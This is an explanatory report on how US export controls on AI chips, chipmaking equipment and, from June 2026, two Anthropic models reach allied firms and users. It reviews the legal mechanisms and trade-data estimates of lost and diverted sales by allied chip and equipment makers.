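# Unintended effects of AI chip and AI model export controls on allies and downstream users

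## How US export controls reach firms and users in other countries

An export control is a law that requires government permission before listed goods, software or technology go to certain destinations, users or uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make them, away from China, and in June 2026 it extended them to two AI models. The AI chip industry spans many countries. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The consulting firm Accenture has estimated that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more before the customer receives it, according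 to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

A US export rule can change what a company or person in a friendly country may sell, buy or use, even when nobody in Washington intended it. How often this happens, how much harm it does, and whether governments should have to assess it beforehand are all disputed. It is clearer that US export law applies to a good deal of trade that takes place entirely outside the United States.

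### Licenses and the agency that issues them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), now rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). When a transaction requires a license, a company must get BIS's permission before going ahead, so the effect of the requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. For advanced chips to China, BIS long applied a presumption of denial, which CSIS describes as a ban in all but name. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review.

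Some US license requirements depend on the item. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled product a code, and the code determines which destinations require a license. Other requirements depend on who will receive the item or how they will use it. BIS also restricts what Americans may do for foreign customers. In October 2022 it told all "US persons", a term that covers both individuals and firms, that they needed a license to support the production of advanced chips in China, even where no American product was involved. A year later it exempted individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in certain partner countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, unless owners from Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China hold a majority of the company.

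A foreign company must first find out whether its product is "subject to the EAR", which means that BIS claims jurisdiction over it. If it is, the company must check whether any rule requires a license for that product, destination, buyer and use. Many products subject to the EAR need no license, but a company has to go through these steps to know that. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, which it uses to write the destination rules. Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, while groups A:1 and A:5 consist mostly of close US partners.

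### How the rules measure a chip

US rules measure AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The regulatory formula is TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second and each step counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length puts chips on a common scale. For example, a chip that handles 8-bit numbers exactly twice as fast as 16-bit numbers gets the same score at both bit lengths.

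The code 3A090 on the Commerce Control List covers AI chips and the memory they use. Within it, 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that also have high performance for their silicon area. 3A090.b covers somewhat less powerful chips, and 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The code 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and other assemblies that contain 3A090 chips. Products with a different primary code that meet the same performance limits carry the suffix ".z".

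After the first controls of October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that, in BIS's view, were nearly as capable of training AI models. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the range of chips covered. Limits on total processing performance (TPP) can also apply to many machines combined. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips sets its data center threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s.

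### Re-exports and American content

US-origin items stay subject to the EAR wherever they are. If a German distributor lawfully buys American servers and resells them to a customer in a third country, the sale is a re-export and US rules apply. The rules also cover a handover between two companies within Germany, which the regulations call an in-country transfer.

BIS's *Part 734* also applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to foreign products if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of their value, or more than 10% for the few destinations under the strictest embargoes. This threshold is known as the de minimis level. If a $50 million European machine contains $10 million of controlled US parts, or 20% of its value, this rule would not make it subject to the EAR when sold to China. With $15 million of such parts, or 30%, it would. Sellers must calculate the share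 themselves. Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, they generally count only parts that would themselves need a license, or a license exception, for the final destination. The same machine can therefore be subject to the EAR when shipped to one country but not when shipped to another.

For some products the threshold for American content is zero. Bits&Chips (2023), a Dutch technology publication, reported that ASML's NXT:1980Di machine lay outside the Dutch government's own restrictions, and that ASML's products had until then escaped US jurisdiction because they contained less than 25% American content. BIS then removed the threshold for lithography equipment of this class when the buyer will use it to make advanced chips. BIS makes an exception where the country of first export has put the equipment on its own control list. Japan had done so in July 2023 and the Netherlands followed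 in September 2024, which, for this provision at least, returned the decision to the Dutch government.

### Foreign products of American technology

A product made abroad with no American parts can still come under US law because of how it is made. The foreign direct product rule covers goods that result directly from specified US technology or software, and goods made in a plant that itself results from them or has a "major component" that does. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A Taiwanese chip factory that uses American production or test machines can easily meet the plant condition.

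Each of the roughly dozen versions of the rule also has a condition about where the product is going or who will get it. In an earlier text of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the version for advanced computing applied to chips on their way to China or Macau. By August 2026 the condition read "any location worldwide". A qualifying AI chip shipped from Taiwan to Brazil is now subject to the EAR, whatever its maker's nationality. The November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

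In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. These cover certain foreign tools that merely contain a chip from a factory that uses American technology. CSIS concludes that "effectively all chips on earth" now count as American for this purpose. The chip condition does exclude very little, but the tool must also be of a listed type and bound for a listed destination or user.

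### Listed buyers, foreign nationals and private letters

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and individuals to which exports of controlled items need a license. For some of them, BIS adds a footnote that applies a matching version of the foreign direct product rule. Footnote 1 dates from August 2020, and the United States used it to stop TSMC and other foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. In October 2023 BIS gave footnote 4 to 13 Chinese entities that develop advanced chips, and foundries anywhere then needed a license to ship to them, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Footnote 5, from December 2024, concerns chipmaking equipment. These rules apply if the supplier knows that a footnoted company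 is a purchaser, an intermediary or the end user, or that the product will go into something that company makes or orders.

A September 2025 rule also extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed entities. BIS (2025) describes the rule in the notice that first suspended it, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

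US export controls also cover the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, known as a deemed export. BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a US laboratory may need a license to share the same technology with one foreign engineer but not another. The rule does not apply to naturalized US citizens or US permanent residents. It also exempts published information and the results of "fundamental research", meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The research exemption does not cover controlled technology that a company gives researchers to use in their work.

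BIS can require a license without publishing a rule. It can tell a company that a given transaction needs one by sending what practitioners call an is-informed letter. Under the direct product rules, it can also give this notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that BIS used the same kind of notice in June 2026 to require a license before any foreign person could use the two most advanced models of Anthropic, a US AI developer.

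### One chip from design to sale

Suppose a company in Israel designs an AI processor with a TPP above 4,800. A foundry in Taiwan makes it, a Taiwanese contractor packages it with Korean memory, and a data center in Malaysia buys it, all without the chip entering the United States.

US law can matter as early as the design stage. If an Israeli firm sends Israeli engineers to a partner's office in California, releasing controlled chip technology to them there is a deemed export. The firm's use of American design software also helps make the finished chip a direct product of US technology.

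The chip becomes subject to the EAR at the foundry, through the software or through the American machines on the production line. The foundry must then classify it. Since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise. The law firm Holland & Knight reports in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that under the November 2026 rule foundries need a license to transfer such chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized", and that a designer with headquarters in Israel cannot become authorized. Unless it is already approved, the Israeli company must wait for a US license before its Taiwanese supplier can deliver the chips.

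For packaging, the Korean memory maker supplies memory stacks that fall under 3A090.c. Since December 2024 it has needed a US license to sell them from Korea to China, but it doesn't need one to sell them to the Taiwanese contractor. A server containing the processor falls under 4A090.

The November 2026 rule requires a license for sales to five countries (Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) unless the buyer qualifies as American. A data center's location in France would not trigger a license requirement, but having a parent company headquartered in China would. Sales to buyers with a footnote designation on the Entity List would need a license in any country. Even after a lawful sale, a data center may need permission under the November 2026 rule if it begins to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

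### What allied governments can do on their own

The Netherlands and Japan control chipmaking equipment under their own laws. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets member states control unlisted items for reasons of public security. The Dutch government used it for its equipment rule of June 2023, which took effect that September. Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 to require licenses for 23 types of equipment starting in July 2023. Neither rule names China, and Reuters reported at the time that Japan would not presume denial of license applications.

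US allies have few counterparts to the American tools. A CSIS survey from early in the second Trump administration found no ally with a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The EU and its members had no end-user list, so they had to use sanctions law against particular companies. Japan's list covered only entities linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

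The explanation is partly historical. Allied systems grew out of international agreements against weapons proliferation, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on a common list of dual-use goods. Adding an item requires consensus among the members, including Russia, and can take up to three years. The founding document also forbids controls directed against any one state. But CSIS does not think law explains everything, since the Dutch and Japanese governments acted under powers they already had. Political will and the capacity to enforce also mattered.

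Firms can easily avoid an export control that doesn't apply outside the country that imposes it. When Japan tightened exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, raised a related problem with allied controls on China in February 2023. He told a Senate committee that Dutch and Japanese companies would remain free to sell China items and services that their American competitors could not. The December 2024 US rules partly closed that gap, and they covered South Korean toolmakers and memory makers even though South Korea's government had not acted.

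### The main measures since 2022

Most of these measures are interim final rules, which take effect at or soon after publication, with public comments to follow. ECRA allows BIS to do this.

| Date | What the measure controlled | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and related support by US persons, all for China | CSIS |
| October 2023 | A wider range of chips and equipment; 13 more Chinese entities, with footnote 4 | CSIS; Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
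| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more equipment, including foreign-made tools; 140 additions to the Entity List | BIS; CSIS |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: chips worldwide and some AI model weights; separate due-diligence duties for foundries and packagers | Morrison Foerster; BIS |
| May 2025 | No new control: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
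| September 2025 | Companies at least 50% owned by listed entities; in suspension since November 2025 | BIS |
| June 2026 | Use of two Anthropic models by any foreign person | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| November 2026 | Chips in data centers that serve Chinese and certain other customers; chip sales to further countries; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Holland & Knight |

The firms and people that US export controls affect but do not target have different legal options. Equipment makers in the Netherlands and Japan, memory makers in South Korea and data center operators in Southeast Asia ship, receive or operate controlled goods, so they can apply for a license or ask BIS for a ruling. A chip designer outside the United States often depends on its foundry to apply. Researchers depend on their university or employer, and users of AI services depend on the provider. When Anthropic could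 not quickly separate foreign users from American ones in June 2026, it switched the two models off for everybody, and customers in allied countries could not apply for a license themselves.

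## What counts as an unintended spillover

Writers on export controls use the phrase "unintended consequences" for different things. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists driving away allies alongside harm to the American chip industry and faster Chinese progress on algorithms. The Wilson Center's *Rethinking Export Controls* urges policymakers to consider the consequences for American, allied and targeted firms together. All of these may be real harms, but they fall on different people.

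A spillover is a control's effect on a third party, compared with what would have happened without the control. A third party is any firm, researcher, user or state other than the controlling state and the intended target. American companies bound by a US rule at home count as part of the controlling side, so Nvidia's lost Chinese orders are a domestic cost of the policy. Faster Chinese progress is an effect on the target. If a Dutch toolmaker loses or gains orders because of the rule, that is a spillover.

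An export control usually covers more people than it targets. A Malaysian company that needs a US license for chips it will use itself is a third party, because the control covers it but the US government does not want to keep the chips from it.

### The comparison that defines the effect

In an invented example, an allied toolmaker sold 100 machines to China in the year before a US control and 90 in the year after. Because Chinese factories were expanding, it would have sold 110 without the control. The control blocked 40 of those sales because the machines depended on American technology. It also stopped a US rival from selling to China, and 20 of the rival's orders went to the toolmaker instead. The toolmaker sold 110 − 40 + 20 = 90 machines, so the spillover is 90 − 110 = −20 machines.

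Comparing the two years gives a loss of 10 machines, half the true loss, because it ignores the growth that the toolmaker missed. Counting only the blocked sales gives a loss of 40, twice the true loss. A before-and-after comparison can even get the direction wrong. If Chinese demand had been about to shrink, so that the toolmaker would otherwise have sold only 80 machines, the same 90 sales would be a gain of 10.

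"Without the control" also needs careful definition, because an older rule usually exists already. The November 2026 rule added license requirements for five countries and ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) calls a worldwide licensing framework. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so the realistic comparison is with a world in which it stayed unenforced. In that comparison, buyers in the five countries face a new burden. Compared with the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, the new rule looks like a relaxation for most of the world.

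Nobody can observe the 110 machines, so economists have to estimate such figures from trade that the control did not affect. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China. Suppose exports of controlled tools grow by 30% to China and 10% elsewhere, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the same gap for uncontrolled products is 5 points, the estimated effect of the control is the remaining 15 points.

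This works only if the two gaps would have been equal without the control. Bonnet and colleagues point out that they might not have been. Chinese industrial policy could raise demand for the products the United States controls, and customers who expect a control may buy early. Early purchases raise exports in one year and lower them in a later one, so the estimated size of a spillover also depends on the period the researcher chooses.

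The method also gives only a net figure. It could detect that the invented toolmaker had lost sales overall but could not distinguish the 40 blocked sales from the 20 diverted ones. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects in the real data.

### What officials wanted and what they expected

A spillover is unintended if the officials who adopted the control did not intend to cause it when they adopted it. The size of the spillover does not depend on anyone's motives.

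An effect can be unintended even if officials expect it, although the word often suggests that nobody saw the effect coming. A city that closes a street to repair a water main knows that the shops there will lose customers, but it does not want to harm them. An effect can be expected or unexpected, and wanted or unwanted, which gives four possibilities.

| State of mind | What it means | Evidence that would point to it |
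|---|---|---|
| Intended | Officials wanted the effect, as an aim or as a means to one | The control would fail without the effect |
| Foreseen and accepted | Officials expected the effect, did not want it, and went ahead | Internal estimates; exemptions for some of those affected |
| Foreseeable but not examined | Officials could have found out with reasonable effort and did not | Earlier episodes or industry warnings, with no sign of analysis |
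| Unforeseeable | No reasonable inquiry at the time would have revealed the effect | No warning in anything then available |

Only the effects in the top row are intended. Estimating effects in advance would help most where officials could have foreseen the harm but did not look for it. Where they foresaw it, an estimate would at least document their choice.

Unforeseeable spillovers of chip controls are harder to find than the word "unintended" suggests, partly because whether an effect is foreseeable depends on how narrowly one describes it. Officials can easily foresee that a foreign government may respond to a control with restrictions of its own, but they may have no way to know which raw material it will restrict.

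It can also be unclear whose expectations count. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS, which issued the November 2026 rule, said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted it. If that is right, what BIS staff expected would be weak evidence of what the drafters expected. What the US government as a whole knew before it acted is a separate factual question.

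### Transfers between firms and losses to the world

In the invented example, the 20 orders that the toolmaker gained and its American rival lost are a transfer. They matter a great deal to both companies and their governments, but they cancel out when the effects on everyone are added up. The 40 blocked machines do not cancel out, because no one delivered them.

The world's loss on those 40 machines is smaller than their price because the toolmaker saved the cost of building them. If each machine would have cost $30 million to build and was worth $50 million to the Chinese buyer, the loss is $20 million per machine, or $800 million in total. The loss is smaller if the toolmaker finds other customers. These figures exclude the control's intended security benefit, so they can't be used to judge whether the control was worthwhile.

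Export controls can shift sales to companies in the country they target. *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023), from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, argues that US controls forced Huawei to produce its own fairly advanced chip. It cites an estimate that this would cost the American chip designer Qualcomm $11.8 billion in sales in 2024. Qualcomm's loss is a domestic cost, but allied suppliers can lose Chinese customers to Chinese competitors in the same way, and those losses are spillovers.

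Governments may view the same shift in trade differently. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (2026), a later paper by Bonnet and colleagues, warns that unilateral controls may redirect supply chains and benefit competing exporters. This is a weakness in the policy for the United States but a gain for the competing exporters, at least until their own governments restrict them too.

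### Legal effects and reactions to them

The most direct spillovers come from the law itself, when a rule forbids a sale or requires a license for it and a company abroad loses the sale or waits for permission. Other spillovers arise because people react to the rule, and these can affect trade that remains legal.

One such reaction is over-compliance, in which a company avoids lawful business to avoid trouble. The November 2026 rule gives suppliers a reason to do this. Jones Day explains that they must ask whether a foreign data center serves Chinese or certain other customers and treat an inability to answer as a warning sign. A supplier may find it cheaper to drop a small data center with poor records than to investigate it, even if all its customers are local.

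Over-compliance is hard to distinguish from lost trust, in which foreign customers choose other suppliers because they fear future restrictions. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York research that found affected US firms avoided even Chinese firms that the controls did not target. The US firms also did not form new relationships with firms in allied countries. CSIS suggests that allied firms may prefer suppliers less likely to burden them with restrictions. But the US firms may instead have become more cautious, or had less money to spend on finding customers.

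Retaliation can also cause shortages in third countries. If China responded to a US control by restricting a raw material, a German factory that neither sold to China nor used American technology could still run short of it. Both the US control and the Chinese restriction would be causes of the shortage.

These differences affect what the state imposing the controls can do about the harm. A license can allow a sale that the law blocked, and clearer guidance may reassure an overcautious supplier. Neither will bring back a customer who has already redesigned its products around another company's chips.

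### Hard cases

When US law bars an American firm from selling machines to a target and an allied firm sells them instead, the ally's gain is a positive spillover. It is usually unintended, because the same sale gives the target the machines the control was meant to deny it.

When a US rule blocks an AI accelerator built for China, the company that supplies the accelerator's memory can lose business even if the rule doesn't restrict the memory itself. The spillover is the memory the supplier can't sell for use elsewhere, which may be much less than the canceled order.

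The US government may list a country because traders divert chips through it. The November 2026 rule lists the five countries because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The cost and delay for honest buyers are a spillover, which the drafters almost certainly foresaw, since they exempted chips for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

When Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June 2026, the loss to American customers was a spillover, because the government's directive did not cover them. Whether the loss to foreign customers was also a spillover depends on whom the government was targeting. If it wanted to stop a few malicious users, nearly all foreign customers were third parties. If it wanted to deny the models to every foreigner, their loss was intended. It is hard to tell which was the case because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the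 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

### Whether allied losses are the purpose of the policy

A critic could object that an ally's lost sales to China are the purpose of the policy, not a side effect. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies make many of the products the United States wants to keep out of China, so a control that left them free to sell would achieve little. CSIS argues that the success of the US strategy depends on its allies' ability to impose their own controls. BIS's December 2024 rules covered certain chipmaking tools made abroad, and it would be odd to call the resulting loss of foreign sales an accident.

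Bonnet and colleagues classify allies' lost exports as an intended effect when the losses come from the foreign direct product rule, the de minimis threshold, or matching controls adopted at American urging. The unintended effect, in their terms, is that allies sell more because Chinese buyers turn to them.

The objection is correct about the blocked sale. When BIS writes a rule to stop a Japanese company from shipping a tool to a Chinese factory, it intends to block that sale. The effect on the Japanese company is still a spillover, because the definition does not depend on motive, but the blocked sale is not an unintended effect.

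The Japanese company's lost income is a foreseen and accepted cost of the control, not the means by which it works. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described export controls as a way to "impose costs on adversaries". If the company had sold the blocked tool to a factory in Texas at the same price, the control would still have achieved everything policymakers wanted, and the ally would have lost nothing.

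This distinction may be too fine for assigning blame, because a toolmaker often has no other buyer and officials know it. It is more useful for deciding what a government should find out beforehand. If officials know that a control will harm an ally, they can estimate the harm and offer compensation or a longer transition without letting the tool reach China.

A state that imposes export controls may also want to protect its own industry. Its toolmakers will complain if foreign competitors pick up the orders they had to refuse, and a rule written to address that complaint is meant to take sales away from allies. In the invented example, this motive would make the loss of the 20 diverted sales intended as well.

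Other allied losses do nothing to keep technology from China. ITIF argues that a company that loses Chinese customers also loses the feedback it needs to improve its products, while Chinese competitors gain that feedback. ITIF is writing about American firms, but the argument applies equally to a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker, whose next machine may then sell less well in Taiwan or South Korea. Lawful orders that a nervous supplier turns down are also losses of this kind.

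Allied governments' own controls are harder to classify. When the Netherlands restricts ASML's exports, the immediate cause of ASML's loss is Dutch law. If the Dutch government would not have acted without American pressure, the loss is also a spillover of US policy. But it still had the chance to weigh that loss and decided to accept it. A company that comes under US law directly, through the foreign direct product rule, doesn't have the protection of its own government making that decision.

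## Lost and diverted sales of allied chip and equipment makers

During the first two years of broad US controls on chipmaking equipment, allied toolmakers as a group probably sold more to China than they would have without the controls. Exporters in Taiwan sold less. Part of the overall gain came from Chinese factories that bought machines early because they feared later restrictions. The best-known dollar estimate of harm, $130 billion, covers American companies, not allied ones. A bill before the US Congress in late 2026 would stop many of the remaining allied sales.

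### Exports before and after the controls

The broadest estimate comes from Bonnet and colleagues, who compared controlled and uncontrolled products in monthly customs records from January 2017 to August 2024. The records cover exports from the United States, the EU, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia. They picked 32 customs codes from the chip industry: 17 for equipment, 13 for chips and other finished components, and 2 for wafers.

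The researchers took the dates of the controls from Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, and grouped them into four waves. The June 2020 and August 2022 waves covered only chips. The October 2022 and November 2023 waves each covered 11 codes for chips and 5 for equipment. The researchers left out additions to the Entity List because those restrict sales to particular companies, not to China as a whole.

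American chip exports to China fell by about 22% in the preferred estimate, which is only weakly significant. Among trade flows that continued, the fall was about 36%. American equipment exports did not change measurably, but equipment exports from the other six economies were 66% higher than the comparison implied, or about $11.45 billion a year above the average before the controls. The results varied widely by exporter.

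| Exporter | Equipment exports to China | Chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| EU | +139% | No clear change |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Japan | +65% | −16% (weakly significant) |
| South Korea | No clear change | No clear change |
| Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

Taiwan is the only economy with clear losses in both columns. Bonnet and colleagues attribute them to its close ties with the American chip industry and its political alignment with Washington. American companies design many of the chips that TSMC makes, so a blocked sale by an American designer may also appear in customs data as a fall in Taiwanese exports. TSMC's own loss would depend on whether it could use the same production lines for other customers.

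The gains in equipment exports were small in the first months after a control and grew after about eight months. The October 2022 measures raised other countries' equipment exports to China by an estimated 28%, and the November 2023 measures by 74%. Chip exports from the other economies rose at first, then fell to about 36% below the comparison by the tenth month, a loss that does not show in the average over the whole period.

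Bonnet and colleagues also convert their results into an equivalent tax or subsidy. They divide the percentage change in exports by the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly trade responds to a 1% change in cost. With an elasticity of 5, a common benchmark, the 66% increase is equivalent to the effect of a subsidy of about 13% on equipment sales to China. The equivalent subsidy is 22% with an elasticity of 3 and less than 10% with an elasticity of 7. By the same calculation, the effect on American chip exports is equivalent to that of a 4% to 7% tax.

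The direction of the equipment result looks more reliable than its size. When the researchers allowed for changes in Chinese demand within broader product groups, the estimated increase fell from 66% to about 37%, though it remained statistically significant. The South Korean data end in December 2023 and no series runs past August 2024, so the data do not cover the December 2024 rules on foreign-made tools and high-bandwidth memory.

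The customs codes are also too broad to separate advanced machines from older ones. Chinese companies that could no longer buy ASML's best machines reportedly bought more of the older models that remained legal. The 139% increase for the EU therefore does not mean that European companies supplied the tools that the US government wanted to keep out of China.

### Machines that American companies ship from Asia

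Customs data record where a machine comes from, which is often not where its maker is headquartered. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares equipment sales in China by the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, with all exports of such equipment from the United States to China. The companies' sales were 1.1 times the exports in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024.

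The companies were increasingly supplying China from factories abroad. KLA has plants in Israel and Singapore, and Lam has built its largest manufacturing site in Malaysia. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that covered only exports from the United States.

Some of Singapore's 94% gain may be revenue of American companies, whose home country imposed the controls. Singapore still gains jobs and investment, but the profits go to those companies' shareholders. This problem is smaller for the EU and Japan, which have large chip equipment makers of their own.

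CSIS also looked at the companies' financial reports and found that the three American companies' revenue from China grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figures are partly estimated). ASML and the two leading Japanese suppliers, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, also did better in China than in the rest of the world. Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6% of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023, although the brokerage Bernstein puts their share at 15%.

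The CSIS figures make it hard to argue that the controls up to 2024 caused a collapse in sales, but without a comparison group they cannot show that allied companies lost nothing.

### Whose loss the $130 billion is

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, examines what happened to American suppliers when BIS restricted their Chinese customers. It covers additions to three BIS lists: the Entity List, the Military End User List, and the Unverified List, which names organizations whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. It identifies the American companies that sold to the listed organizations using FactSet Revere, a commercial database of supply relationships drawn from company filings, press releases and news reports.

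The researchers' share-price analysis covers 156 American suppliers and 250 listing announcements between 2010 and 2022. They predicted each supplier's share price from how it usually moves with the market and other common factors, then compared the prediction with the actual price around the announcement. In the 20 days after a Chinese customer was added to a list, the supplier's shares fell by about 2.5% more than predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or about $134 billion across all 156, which the researchers report as $130 billion.

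The $130 billion is therefore a fall in the stock market value of American companies, not lost sales or an annual cost. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, the revised version of the paper, attributes the loss to "domestic suppliers" in its abstract. These suppliers included more than chipmakers and came from many industries, most commonly electronics and industrial machinery. The figure includes no allied companies, so it doesn't measure what US controls cost allies.

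Over the three years after a listing, the suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6% and their employment by 7.1% compared with similar American companies that exported to China. They formed at least 60% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues looked for replacement customers in the United States, the EU, and a group made up of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia, and found no significant increase in any of the three.

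In this sample, trade did not move from China to friendly countries, at least within three years, although officials sometimes hope that it will. The researchers counted customer relationships, however, so they would have missed a supplier selling more to an existing Japanese customer.

Crosignani and colleagues examined foreign companies separately, in a sample of 7,591 suppliers to the listed Chinese organizations. Revenue at the non-American suppliers rose after the listings, and the effect was stronger for those headquartered in US-allied countries. Their operating profit also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. The researchers treated all of these companies as exempt from US rules, but the foreign direct product rule probably covered some of them, and their lost sales would make the estimated gain too small.

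Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura (2024), as summarized by Bonnet and colleagues, found that Japanese exports of high-end chips to China fell significantly after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List.

### Research budgets and a simulated break with China

Companies that lose Chinese revenue may spend less on research, which would hurt them in every market. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* tested this on the 30 American and foreign chip companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index. It used the companies' statements on earnings calls to decide which of them the controls had affected, and compared their research spending in the two years before and after the controls.

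After the October 2022 controls, affected companies raised research spending by 68% and unaffected ones by 27%. After the 2019 listing of Huawei, affected and unaffected companies both raised it by about 30%. Patent filings grew by 21% at companies affected by the Huawei listing and by 12% at unaffected companies. Patent data for the period after the 2022 controls were not yet available. CSIS found no company that reported a decline in innovation because of the controls.

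The 2022 comparison is weak evidence of what the controls caused. The affected companies sell the chips and tools that AI data centers need, and that market was growing much faster than the rest of the industry. CSIS names this growth and government subsidies as possible explanations. The affected companies might have spent even more without the controls. The sample also includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it would miss any that had shrunk enough to drop out. CSIS doesn't report results for allied companies separately.

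The largest figures for allied gains come from ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, which simulates American chip companies losing the whole Chinese market, something that has not happened. China bought about $151 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7% of them. In the simulation, companies from other countries take over those American sales, worth about $77 billion a year.

The model divides the lost sales in proportion to each country's share of the world market once American companies are out of it:

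gain = lost US sales × country's share ÷ (1 − US share)

For each of nine types of chip, ITIF divides the lost American sales among foreign companies in proportion to their market shares. If American companies held half the market for a product and Japanese companies held 20%, Japanese companies would receive 40% of the lost American sales. Overall, South Korean companies would gain $20.6 billion, EU companies $15.3 billion, Taiwanese companies $14.1 billion and Japanese companies $12.3 billion, together about 81% of the American loss. Chinese companies would gain $9.1 billion. In memory chips alone, South Korean companies would gain $16.1 billion of the $20.1 billion that American companies would lose.

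These gains depend on ITIF's stated assumption that the United States doesn't use the foreign direct product rule. It already uses the rule for advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory, so South Korean memory makers could not freely take over American sales of those products. The model also assumes that Chinese buyers replace every lost purchase and that rivals have the capacity to fill the orders. Its estimates are useful as a rough upper limit on diverted chip sales, but they don't cover equipment.

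ITIF warned in a 2023 report that stronger controls would harm allied chip companies. That warning is compatible with the simulation if it concerns controls that allies join or that bind their firms, and if the simulation leaves allied firms free to sell.

### ASML, Tokyo Electron and the South Korean memory makers

ASML is the clearest example of sales to China rising and then falling back. Since 2019, the Netherlands has barred the company from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In 2023, the Dutch government extended the restriction to the best of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

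| Period | China's share at ASML | Measured against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | Equipment sales | Hindustan Times |
| 2024 | 40% | Equipment sales | Hindustan Times |
| 2025 | 29.1% | Total net sales | Zhang |
| January to September 2026 | 19% | Revenue | Hindustan Times |
| 2026, company forecast | About 20% | Total net sales | Zhang |

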